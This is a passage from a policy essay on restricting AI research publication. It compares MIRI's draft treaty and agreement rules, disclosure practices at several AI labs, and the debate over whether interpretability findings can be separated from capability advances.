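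Stopping the work early also avoids having to keep a finished result secret. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. When a reviewer holds back a paper whose main idea fits in two sentences, every author and referee still knows the idea and could leak it. That risk would not arise if the team had seen its topic on a restricted list and chosen another project.

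Countries that distrust each other have a further reason to want a list. The agreement would start with the United States and China, and each would suspect the other's reviewers of clearing papers that helped their own side. An agreed list would at least let inspectors from both countries check a paper against the same text. Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits on training partly because numbers prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language. But they offer no numbers for research, so their research rules are open to the same disputes.

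### Article VIII of the draft treaty

*Article VIII* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty restricts research in five categories:

1. improvements to the methods used to create frontier models (the most advanced ones) that would make models more capable, or make it more efficient to develop, deploy or use AI;
2. distributed or decentralised training, and training methods optimised for widely available or consumer hardware;
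3. AI paradigms other than machine learning;
4. advances in the manufacture of AI chips or their components;
5. the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

Most of these criteria classify work by topic. A reviewer can recognise a paper on decentralised training from its subject, and engineers can measure whether a new chip is more efficient than an old one. The category on frontier methods is harder to apply because it combines a topic with an effect. The draft treaty defines the topic very broadly, including architectures, the selection and generation of training data, training algorithms, and post-training (any training after a model's initial training). It leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. The treaty sets no minimum size for the effect, so a method that saved one percent of the computation would qualify.

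The treaty would create an international agency with a Research Controls division, to which each member state would send a representative. The division would classify all restricted research as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Governments would have to prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing banned research, and could not assist, encourage or share it themselves. Forbidden assistance would include funding, supervising, teaching and publishing.

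The division would also interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions about them and revise them. The drafters had good reason to allow revision. They note that AlphaGo, a leading AI system of 2016, doesn't fit the way developers now divide their work into pre-training, post-training and running the finished model. A list of categories written in 2016 would therefore fit today's research poorly.

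But each revision replaces a rule that researchers could read in advance with a new decision by officials. If waiting would pose a security risk, the agency's director could move the boundary of restricted research at once. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of a council of fifteen states approved it. The director could use this power to restrict a new technique within hours. The power would be less useful to a safety team whose urgent finding fell within restricted research, unless the director agreed that withholding the finding was a security risk.

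Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for their version of Article VIII. Under that act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless officials release it. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that prohibited certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. A biologist can find out which organism a piece of DNA came from, but a reviewer applying the category on frontier methods has to decide whether a method "would improve" models that nobody has yet trained with it. For this category at least, a rule written in advance still requires a forecast.

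### What the agreement exempts

Scher and colleagues narrowed several of the categories in their November 2025 text.

| | Draft treaty | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier methods | Any improvement in capability or efficiency | Training improvements that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
| Decentralised training | All methods | Methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that developers optimise to evade the limits |
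| Other AI paradigms | A restricted category | Restricted if the work would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Research on specific applications | No exemption | "Permitted and encouraged" if it doesn't advance general capabilities |
| Alignment and interpretability | Named only as work that states may choose to fund | Not named in the research article |
| Safety evaluations | Possible exception to the training limits | Possible exception to the training limits |
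| Approval of lasting changes | Majority of a fifteen-member council | United States and China, each with a veto |

Article VIII of the agreement exempts by name only research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. It does not list alignment, interpretability or evaluation, which would fit badly there because safety researchers mostly study general-purpose models.

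The article can be read as giving safety research some protection. It begins by restricting "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. In its summary, MIRI describes this as explicitly permitting any research that does neither. On that reading, an interpretability paper with no bearing on how to train a better model would be legal, as would most evaluations. But if a paper did materially advance capabilities, its contribution to safety would not count in its favor. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, this is closer to the absolute standard than the comparative one, although the agreement ignores small advances.

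A different article, on training, explicitly mentions safety evaluations. It would let the agreement's technical body allow exceptions to the limits on training runs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An evaluator with such an exception might train a larger model than the rules normally permit, but the exception would not settle whether the evaluator could publish a new method found in the process.

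The lack of a named exemption is surprising, because the agreement depends on alignment research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once the alignment field has spent years solving problems, and they want the world to direct resources to alignment during the halt. One reason to leave out an exemption is that developers could abuse it. Hendrycks and Mazeika's example of modelling user preferences shows how easily a laboratory could describe a capability project as alignment research.

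The agreement's narrower wording also makes the rules harder to apply. Under the draft treaty, a reviewer only has to identify a training method as decentralised to decide that it is restricted. Under the agreement, the reviewer must predict whether the method would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The agreement's article restricts dramatic savings in computation, but in the notes below it the authors call for a ban on "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". Reviewers who followed the article and reviewers who followed the notes would reach different decisions on many papers.

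### Two safety papers under the rule on frontier methods

Most of the prompt-learning paper falls outside this rule because it explains how an existing model works without improving the method that produced it. The exception is a paragraph near the end that suggests a cheaper architecture. The draft treaty counts architectures as frontier methods and lower costs as efficiency, so it restricts the paragraph if an untested suggestion can be an "improvement". The Research Controls division would decide whether it can.

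Under the agreement, the reviewer would have to decide whether the saving is dramatic. Halving the cost of training would be small compared with the transformer's factor of 7.2, so a reviewer following the article could reasonably clear the paper. A reviewer following the notes would hold it because the design might make AI more efficient to train.

Alignment methods are more at risk of restriction. Suppose a team trains a finished model further so that it works out what a user wants before it acts. The model now disregards instructions less often, as the team intended. Because it misunderstands fewer requests, the share of programming tasks it completes in a test set also rises from 55 to 62 percent. The draft treaty restricts this research because further training is a frontier method and the higher score is an improvement in capability. The treaty makes no exception for the team's purpose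 or the gain in safety.

The agreement would restrict this method only if the gain were a significant step toward superintelligent performance. A gain of seven percentage points on one test probably isn't, but Scher and colleagues set no numerical threshold. Even if the team could publish the method, developers might not be able to use it. The agreement limits training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations to techniques on an approved list, so a new alignment method would have to be added first.

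Suppose the team gets the same behaviour, and the same 62 percent, from a carefully written prompt. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the rule on frontier methods doesn't apply in either text. Scher and colleagues know that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better, and they want the technical body to watch for such gains. Still, a reviewer applying the rule would hold the earlier paper and clear this one, although both make the model equally more capable.

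### "Somewhat broad within AI"

Critics can fairly object that the draft treaty's wording would cover a large part of alignment research. Researchers often align models by training them, and a model that does what its user intends is usually more useful. Interpretability and evaluation are less affected because they mostly involve studying existing models.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope that their restriction can be fairly narrow and do negligible damage outside AI, "even if it must be somewhat broad within AI". When they announced the agreement, they said it would effectively halt all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities. This reassures chemists and doctors who use AI, but safety researchers work within AI, where Scher and colleagues accept that the rule may be broad.

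A better defence of a broad rule is that it buys time. Suppose that superintelligence would arrive in *T* years without a halt and in *H* years with one, and that the restrictions reduce the safety field's yearly output to a fraction *s* of what it would otherwise be. The field gets more done before superintelligence arrives if

*s* × *H* > *T*

If, for example, *T* is four years and *H* is twenty, safety researchers get more done in total as long as they keep more than a fifth of their output. Someone who expects a long halt can therefore accept many wrongly held papers. But if the agreement collapsed and superintelligence arrived after five years, they would have needed to keep more than four-fifths of their output to get more done than without the halt.

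The calculation also assumes that a year of safety research is worth the same with or without a halt. People who hope to use more capable AI systems for alignment research would reject that assumption, because a halt would prevent developers from building those systems. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help might not be capable enough to solve the problem, and that more capable ones might be too dangerous to rely on. They concede that the plan might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. A reader who disagrees with them will probably think a broad rule's losses outweigh its benefits.

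Even a broad rule would be less damaging if the division classified most safety work as controlled. Scher describes a possible system in which organisations doing controlled research would register their plans with the authorities before starting and submit their results before publication, possibly to automated classifiers that could answer quickly. The reviewer would check only whether the work was banned. Registration would also protect honest researchers, since a registered project could break the rules only if the authorities had classified it wrongly or the researchers had departed from their plan.

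The outcome for the alignment team depends almost entirely on whether its method is controlled or banned, and neither text gives a criterion for deciding. Scher's 2026 paper deliberately leaves open which research to prohibit, and he warns that governments could implement restrictions badly and damage research they meant to allow. In his 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher had already acknowledged that distinguishing benign from dangerous AI was one of the difficulties of verifying a treaty.

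Both texts provide for accidental discoveries. Each country would set up a secure channel for researchers to report findings that turn out to be restricted. The prompt-learning team could use it to hand over the idea for a cheaper design and then publish the rest of the paper. The channel would help most when researchers notice what they have found and can remove it without spoiling the paper.

Scher also mentions some criteria that need much less interpretation, though they apply to training instead of papers. A government could require that no more than 5 percent of a model's training data be computer code, to keep the model from becoming good enough at programming to automate AI research. Inspectors could also read the code for a large training run and check it for relevant methods that were not already known. The agreement's list of approved techniques also needs little interpretation,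 because an inspector only has to compare the method with the list.

Strict rules on training could make it safer to be lenient about publication. If inspectors kept unapproved methods off large clusters, a dangerous paper that reviewers missed would do less harm, since most developers with enough chips to exploit it would not be allowed to. Reviewers could then approve more of the doubtful safety papers. MIRI's drafts restrict training but also ban the publication of banned research. Scher's account of verification suggests why MIRI might want both restrictions: inspectors can read the code only on clusters they know about, so a government with a secret data centre could still use published methods to train a model.

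## The case for judgment by researchers and their labs

MIRI now drafts rules for everyone's research, but in 2018 it left decisions about its papers to its own researchers. Several AI companies also decide case by case what to publish. People who favour this approach argue that researchers and their employers understand the work better than an official checking it against a list, and can act on what they know before anyone has written a paper.

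### What insiders know

The prompt-learning paper leaves out things that its team knows. One member may have spent a month trying to build the cheaper design and given up, or a colleague may have got it working last week. In the earlier example, the reviewer held the paper if the design had a 30 percent chance of working and cleared it at 10 percent. An outside reviewer would have to guess which figure was closer, while the team might be able to rule one out. The team's employer would also know whether its next model already used something similar.

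Insiders can also decide sooner, because someone in the lab can raise the question the day an idea comes up, when only a few people know about it. The lab could then tell the team to publish the mechanism without pursuing the architecture, or give the architecture to a separate group that doesn't publish.

A lab also doesn't need a definition that holds for every paper. The draft treaty's rule on frontier methods would restrict the alignment team's training method but allow a prompt that had the same effect. People in a lab could see that the method and the prompt improved the model's capabilities by the same amount, and treat the two papers alike.

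These advantages matter most when the decision depends on facts about the work itself. It is less clear that insiders can predict how other people will use a result years later, as MIRI acknowledged when it explained its policy.

### MIRI's default of not publishing

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 update our new research directions* that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific benefit to safety. Its researchers were working on what he calls deconfusion, which means making ideas such as "optimisation" clear enough that people can think about alignment without talking nonsense.

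Soares used two analogies for how such work might affect capabilities. In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the rounding error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing something like it wouldn't help anyone build a more capable model. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Soares thought MIRI's results might resemble either one, and that it was very difficult to tell which in advance. He concluded that MIRI should be slow to release them, possibly very slow.

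The people closest to this work did not claim they could forecast its effects. Keeping it in-house gave them time to find out where an idea led. An outside reviewer could also impose a delay, but would learn little from it unless somebody kept working on the idea.

Soares also argues that the prospect of publication affects how researchers think. Many at MIRI shied away from having alignment ideas because those ideas might also help capabilities. When MIRI held retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely.

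The evidence for this is researchers' own accounts, and Soares does not compare the results they produced in open and closed settings. If those accounts are right, they are a reason to worry about Scher's idea of registering controlled research before it starts, because researchers would have to think about a project's dangers at the stage when MIRI's staff found such worries most inhibiting.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, to get criticism from outsiders and to show donors what they were paying for. The longer it withheld a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely it was that someone would waste effort rediscovering it. He was less worried about depriving other researchers of insights, because few of them seemed to be getting much from MIRI's published work.

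On one reading of the policy, researchers could release their work without further procedure if they all thought it should obviously be public. This minimizes bureaucracy, but it works only if they are hard to convince that it should be public. Machine-learning researchers build careers on publications, so they may judge their own work "obviously safe" when the evidence doesn't support that.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's decision to withhold research was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences, but MIRI has provided little such data. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) repeats Soares's December 2020 verdict that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and explains why MIRI now expects to put policy and communications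 ahead of research. The update doesn't assess the disclosure policy or make clear whether it still applies. Outsiders who never saw the work can't tell whether secrecy contributed to the failure, or whether publication would have advanced capabilities.

### Conjecture's three labels

Conjecture, an alignment company founded in 2022, turned similar worries into a written procedure, its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published that July. An infohazard, or "information hazard", is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally about as capable as people, and not information that would merely embarrass the company.

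The policy's premise is that some employees are certain to come across ways to make AI more capable while doing alignment research. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, argued that current models are often less useful than they could be because they don't do what people want, so even modest progress in alignment may make them more capable in practice.

Under the policy, every project gets one of three labels.

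| Label | Who may know | Who must agree before more people can know |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a list | To make it private: every member of the project and the coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as the staff of another alignment organisation | To make it public: every member of the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody |

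When a project began, its leader and the "infohazard coordinator", Leahy, discussed what it covered, what people had already written down and who needed to know about it. Then they chose a label. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. If a new project could conceivably lead to more capable AI, the default label was "secret".

Each secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and any facts they could share more widely. Leahy had access to all these projects, so at least one person knew about all the company's work. To add someone to a secret project, a member talked to its leader and then gave the other members a chance to object. Leahy settled any dispute and could veto even a unanimous choice. The policy required the company to dismiss anyone who deliberately broke the rules, including senior executives.

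The lists were short for a mathematical reason. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* people all do so is

*q*<sup>*n*</sup>

Conjecture calculated that for 30 people this comes to 74 percent if *q* is 0.99 but only 21 percent if *q* is 0.95. Readers of the policy noticed that a larger team will find it harder to change a project from secret to private, because the change needs unanimous consent. By the same formula, if each member agrees with probability 0.9, a team of three will agree unanimously 73 percent of the time, and a team of ten only 35 percent. Readers also worried that projects would have to wait for a busy coordinator.

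If the prompt-learning team had worked at Conjecture, its project would probably have started as secret, since a study of how models learn from examples could conceivably suggest a better architecture. Once the team had its results, it could have moved the architecture idea into a separate secret project and proposed releasing the rest. Similarly, if someone on a public project thinks of an experiment that might help capabilities, Conjecture's policy suggests a secret spin-off to find out how risky the experiment is. Conjecture preferred to label whole projects because employees would struggle to keep track of individual ideas, and it accepted that some harmless material would stay secret.

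The policy also barred employees from revealing that Conjecture was using, or even interested in using, an already published technique to train networks faster, because the company feared that its interest would draw other people's attention to the technique. A reviewer of manuscripts would never see this kind of disclosure.

Conjecture's policy required employees to consult outside experts before making anything public. The company was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others, for this role. These experts could catch papers that shouldn't be published but that the company had missed. The policy didn't require outside review of decisions to keep work secret, so it offered much less protection against withholding papers wrongly.

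According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Conjecture said other organisations had been supportive but none had publicly committed to a similar policy. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was coming to an end and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence. Any part of the policy that still applies probably governs very little research.

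### Companies with products to protect

Unlike MIRI, the companies that train the most advanced models have products to sell. A finding that makes models cheaper to train is usually both a capability advance and a trade secret. When such a company holds back a paper, either concern about advancing capabilities or commercial interest would explain the decision.

In 2023, Anthropic's public account of its research suggested that it generally kept capability work private and published the rest. A reader asked whether this was too simple. Anthropic regards training models on human preferences as safety research, but the technique also makes models more valuable. An Anthropic researcher replied that the company does not assume that any area of research is safe to publish. It weighs how much each release is expected to help safety against the risk of accelerating AI, and formally reviews difficult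 cases. The researcher thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considers safe.

On this description, Anthropic uses something close to Hendrycks and Mazeika's comparative standard, and its stated criterion is entirely about danger. Consistent with that, in 2026 it published the attack on HAWK and withheld the later cryptographic findings, although it consulted the government about those. But the company also has commercial reasons for secrecy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits it to publishing reports on the risks of its models, with redactions to protect sensitive details about, for example, its training methods. A rival could use those details to build a better model, so someone reading a redacted report can't tell whether Anthropic was more worried about the dangers of a more capable model or about losing business to a competitor.

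Most of what outsiders know about Google DeepMind comes from researchers who spoke to the *Financial Times* in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy intended to protect the company's lead. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, the company places an embargo of up to six months on content it considers strategic.

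Managers have blocked other papers altogether. According to ITdaily, these include papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models and comparisons that make Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

None of these accounts mentions a criterion based on danger. The unfavourable comparisons are the easiest to interpret, since knowing that Gemini had done worse than a competitor would benefit customers and evaluators but would hardly help anyone build a more capable model. The work on OpenAI's weaknesses is more ambiguous. DeepMind might have wanted to keep attackers from exploiting them or to avoid a public quarrel.

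Commercial secrecy can still hold back important capability advances. Xataka On quotes a DeepMind researcher who can't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and a reviewer worried about danger would also have had good reason to withhold it, because the architecture saved so much computation. But a company that withholds a paper to stay ahead will keep using the finding in its own models, so the secrecy slows only its rivals.

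OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", as Axios reported. The following year it initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. Leahy, then a student, built a setup for training a similar model in a dormitory room, which suggests that one lab's restraint can achieve little when others are able to repeat its work. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition as well as safety as reasons for leaving out the model's architecture and training method.

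The table separates the criteria that each lab has stated, or that its researchers have described to reporters.

| Lab | Criteria about danger | Criteria about commercial advantage | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Alignment insights might lead to capability advances | None stated | Whether its unpublished work had any bearing on capabilities |
| Conjecture | Information might speed up AGI | None stated | Whether keeping a training technique secret also helped the business |
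| Anthropic | Safety benefit against risk of acceleration | None stated for papers | Why it redacts details of its training methods |
| Google DeepMind | None in the 2025 accounts | Strategic content, sensitive information about Gemini, unfavourable comparisons | Why it held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI | Safety and security concerns | Competition | Whether either reason alone would have been enough in 2023 |

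### The conflict of interest

The main objection to all these arrangements is that authors and employers are judging their own case. Their interests can produce mistakes in either direction, as the earlier comparison shows if everything is in months of work by the safety field. Let *c* be what the employer expects to lose by helping its rivals and *a* what the authors expect to gain from publishing, each converted into the number of months that the lab would trade for it. The lab then holds the paper if

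*p* × *t* + *c* > *L* + *a*

If the cheaper design has a 10 percent chance of working, publishing the prompt-learning paper brings later systems forward by an expected 0.6 months, while holding it delays safety work by one month. A disinterested reviewer would therefore clear it. An employer that counts its own commercial loss from publication as another half a month would put the total harm of publishing at 1.1 months and hold the paper.

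If the chance is 30 percent, the expected acceleration is 1.8 months, and a disinterested reviewer would hold the paper. But if the authors decide, and a well-received paper is worth a month to them, they weigh two months of benefit against 1.8 and publish. In both cases the public would see only whether the paper was published.

Employees could tell the public more, but some have reason to hesitate. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration among DeepMind employees in London over legal limits on what they can say. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), they are challenging contract clauses that restrict criticism of the company for life. Google replied that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has already changed new employees' contracts, but researchers want the old agreements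 changed too. The dispute isn't specifically about papers, but a researcher who believed that managers had buried a result to protect Gemini would have to consider that contract before saying so.

Defenders of the labs reply that outside reviewers would know less, a limitation that the Public Cryptography Study Group recognised in itself. Even an impartial reviewer may hold back a harmless paper because they don't know that a cheaper design failed last month. The lab would have to explain the dangerous part to an outsider for them to make an informed decision, which adds another person who could leak it.

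This is a good argument for getting the facts from insiders but a weaker one for letting them decide, because an outside reviewer could ask the team about its failed experiments, although the team might slant its answers. An outside reviewer could also know something the lab doesn't. For example, if three labs had each found the same mechanism, each might withhold its paper to keep the idea from the others. A body that saw all three manuscripts would realise that the secrecy was achieving very little.

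One compromise is to let the lab decide which papers to withhold and have an outsider check its decisions afterwards. Anthropic has moved some way toward this with its risk reports, which it aims to submit to independent reviewers. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside audit of the reports but has not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same article describes an incident that Anthropic redacted from a report. The company's own model, Claude, read the account, judged it important and said that Anthropic could publish it in some form. An auditor with similar access to withheld papers could look for cases where the lab cited danger but more likely wanted to avoid embarrassment.

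No lab has published an error rate for its publication decisions, and none of these five publishes a record of its refusals. A lab could make at least a rough estimate by checking whether other teams have since published the findings in papers it held back two years ago, and whether anyone used those findings to build more capable systems. It could also report how many papers it had held back for danger and how many for commercial reasons, without revealing their contents. Even the NSA's voluntary scheme has a public count of the manuscripts it handled and the two it objected to.

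## The case that safety and capability findings cannot be separated

The NSA, MIRI's proposed agency and the AI labs would all have to distinguish findings that mainly help safety from findings that mainly help capabilities in order to hold some papers and clear others. Some interpretability researchers doubt that anyone can make this distinction. They think that understanding how a network works helps a person both control it and improve it, so even a reviewer who knew everything the authors know could not sort the findings. George Davida raised a related objection in cryptography when he doubted that a reviewer could separate basic research from applied.

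Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by working out what its individual parts compute. Hobbhahn and Chan asked how much of this work should be made public in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023). They included statements from five other people alongside their own view, and many readers replied.

### One tech tree

Hobbhahn and Chan describe several ways interpretability research could advance capabilities. A change meant to make a network easier to understand might also make it perform better, though they knew of no case where it had. A finding might give someone else the idea for a new design, as the work on induction heads did for H3. Tools for looking inside a model could also speed up ordinary development, because each round of training and correction takes less time if a developer can check whether the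 model has learned a concept. An auditor could use the same check to see whether the model has learned something dangerous.

By 2023, very few capability gains had come from a detailed understanding of neural networks. Hobbhahn and Chan did not find this very reassuring, because they thought interpretability's potential to advance capabilities was likely proportional to its usefulness for alignment. Interpretability might have done little for capabilities only because it was not yet good enough to be very useful for anything.

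Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who wrote one of the statements, suggested that alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand in C, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. Bushnaq expected that level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements, because developers had found current architectures mostly by guesswork and were probably far from the limits of their hardware and data.

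One reader described the same position as "it's all one tech tree", after the diagrams in strategy games that show which inventions a player needs to unlock others. This reader thought the theory of neural networks wouldn't divide into separate branches for building powerful AI and directing it, just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide into separate branches for reactors and bombs. Directing powerful AI is probably harder than building it, so whoever solves alignment will have worked out most of what it takes to build it.

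A reader replying to Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) argued that effective alignment research is capability research almost by definition, because the ability to steer a powerful system is itself a powerful capability. This claim is too strong, because a method for making a model refuse requests for help with weapons gives the developer more control without letting the model do anything new or making it cheaper to build. It is harder to dismiss the claim that most useful findings advance both safety and capabilities to some degree.

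### Why some would close the research

Soares accepted that there was a trade-off and thought researchers would eventually have to work in private. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he wanted it to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected a field successful enough to matter to come across serious capability improvements before it made AI safe. He therefore wanted a network of people in different organisations who would share findings freely among themselves and commit to not using them to advance capabilities. But he thought it much more important for people doing outright capability research to keep their work private.

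Bushnaq wanted people to prepare for this early, because researchers had no secure way to share dangerous findings across organisations, and setting one up late would take time when they had the least to spare. They could start with confidentiality agreements, even ones that relied on honour instead of law. A reader of Soares's essay outlined a fuller system, with a central list of trusted people and organisations, agreed security levels, and a forum off the public internet, but accepted that it would slow the research down.

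James Payor thought researchers were already publishing too much. Much of the prestige they hoped to gain would come from capabilities researchers, who would give the most credit to whatever helped them most. Payor also described a cycle in which researchers come to understand their networks a little better, somebody uses that understanding to design a better architecture or build a larger model, and the researchers then have a more complicated network to explain. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) adds that companies have commercial reasons to steer idealistic researchers toward safety work that the companies can reuse in products.

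Some people want alignment researchers to publish no technical ideas about AI at all. Far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to align it, so most of those who could use a public idea will use it to build powerful AI faster. Withholding ideas would slow alignment research too, but on this view what matters is whether that research is finished before powerful AI is built.

A closed network would have trouble deciding whom to admit. One reader pointed out in 2023 that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. Others thought its interpretability team worked largely independently of the company's commercial aims. If the network admitted the team, it would be relying on its members to keep useful findings from their colleagues, but if it didn't, it would lose some of the most productive people in the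 field.

### Why others would publish by default

An extra finding adds much more to a small field than to a large one, so other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance in numbers. One reader of Hobbhahn and Chan argued that publishing was very good for relative progress because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities.

Some made-up figures show how strong this argument could be. Suppose ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and all are equally productive. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress would speed up by about a tenth, and merely publishing their safety work should speed it up by less. Let *g* be the fraction by which publication speeds up capability progress, and *d* the fraction by which secrecy slows safety work. Safety researchers get more done before AI reaches a given level if they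 publish, provided that

1 / (1 + *g*) > 1 − *d*

If *g* is 0.1, publishing leaves them time for 91 percent of the work they could otherwise do. Secrecy would be better only if it slowed them by less than 9 percent.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a safety researcher's findings are no more useful for capabilities than anyone else's. Hobbhahn and Chan note that a few findings have most of the impact. They imagine a breakthrough in understanding superposition, the way networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons. In their example, it cuts the computation transformers need by a factor of ten, which would equal about two years of progress at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite. As with the NSA's 46 papers, a clean record on minor results is little evidence that a major one would be safe to publish.

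Another argument for openness is that much of interpretability consists of tools, which improve when many people use them. In a reply to Soares, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn compared these tools with PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. Thousands of people improved it by complaining, correcting the documentation and adding small features. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could by then look inside their models fairly easily and did so. A closed network could keep an insight private without losing much of the insight's value, but it would have trouble replacing the thousands of users who improve a tool.

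Secrecy would also make recruiting harder, as Soares had expected at MIRI. Newcomers outside the small circles where drafts circulate would not see the work. An academic at the University of Melbourne wrote that colleagues there were publishing many papers that alignment researchers might call capability work. If some of them moved to interpretability because it was interesting or prestigious, they would probably choose topics useful for both safety and capabilities, which the academic still counted as progress.

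Researchers also need criticism, and alignment researchers may need it more than capability researchers do. Researchers can test an idea for a better architecture by training a small model and measuring whether it predicts text more accurately. They have fewer tests of that kind for a theory of how models might deceive their developers, so they rely more on other people to find its flaws.

Two of the five statements clearly favoured publishing. A contributor who signed only as Richard would publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work and thought there were far bigger things to worry about. Neel Nanda expected that a real understanding of networks would help capabilities and alignment in a fairly correlated way, which is close to Bushnaq's premise. But Nanda thought "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard and that trying to track every indirect effect would paralyse researchers.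 He thought it was better to ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. The mechanism in the prompt-learning paper would pass that test, but the paragraph suggesting a more efficient architecture might not.

Nanda cared more about which research people chose to do, since work that would be harmful to publish was usually not worth doing. Stephen Casper, who wrote another of the statements, also thought people should often avoid research too risky to publish. But choosing a safer project is easiest before the work starts, and a prepublication reviewer sees only the finished paper.

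### A wider audience by stages

Hobbhahn and Chan took a position between these. They would circulate work with high capability potential among a few trusted people and organisations at first, and publish work with low potential widely. They saw two steps between a confidential draft and a conference paper: a post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, and a public preprint.

One factor they would weigh is how foundational a finding is, because an insight into how networks work in general could change how people design or train them. They saw less risk in methods for detecting something inside a model, and very little in another example of a kind of mechanism already described. They advised authors to consider who needed to read the work, to ask someone senior if unsure, and to be cautious by default because publication can't be undone. They thought newcomers working without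 a mentor shouldn't worry much, since their first projects were very unlikely to do harm.

Applied to the prompt-learning paper, these factors suggest different treatment for different parts.

| Part of the paper | Factors that apply | Release that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| The parts of the network that search and copy | Explains something basic about how models learn, but resembles the known work on induction heads | Trusted readers first, then a forum post or preprint |
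| Switching those parts off as a check for auditors | A method of detection with a narrow use | Public |
| The suggestion of a cheaper architecture | Could change how developers design models | Trusted readers only |

The first row is difficult because the decision depends on how new the mechanism is. The team could publish at once if it is just another induction head, but a new explanation of learning from prompts is foundational and calls for caution. Hobbhahn and Chan don't say how much weight to give each factor, so a reviewer would need to know the earlier literature well and use judgment.

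The team's audience is another reason to share the paper with a small group first, because its main readers are auditors and a confidential draft could reach many of them. But Hobbhahn and Chan thought a fairly small community produced most of the direct alignment benefit of any project, so this factor alone would favour starting with a confidential draft for nearly every interpretability paper, including the harmless ones.

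### Unequal amounts

If every useful interpretability finding helps both safety and capabilities, all of them would fail Hendrycks and Mazeika's absolute standard. Their comparative standard could still separate the findings, because it depends on how much each one helps safety and capabilities.

The result depends on whether the two effects always keep the same proportion. In the earlier comparison, a reviewer holds a paper if the expected harm from faster capability progress exceeds *L*, the expected loss to safety work. If the harm is always the same multiple *r* of that loss, the reviewer holds the paper if

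*r* × *L* > *L*, or *r* > 1

Because the size of the finding cancels out, a reviewer should either hold every paper or clear every paper, and would gain nothing by reading them. This helps explain how people who accept strict proportionality can reach opposite conclusions, since some think *r* is above one for the whole field and others think it is below.

Nobody in the 2023 exchange showed that *r* is constant, and there is some reason to think it isn't. Casper listed several types of techniques that tend to make a network easier to interpret but worse at its task, such as forcing information through a narrow bottleneck. Publishing one of these would probably do little to advance capabilities. Even the reader who described a single tech tree accepted that some insights might help one side a bit more than the other.

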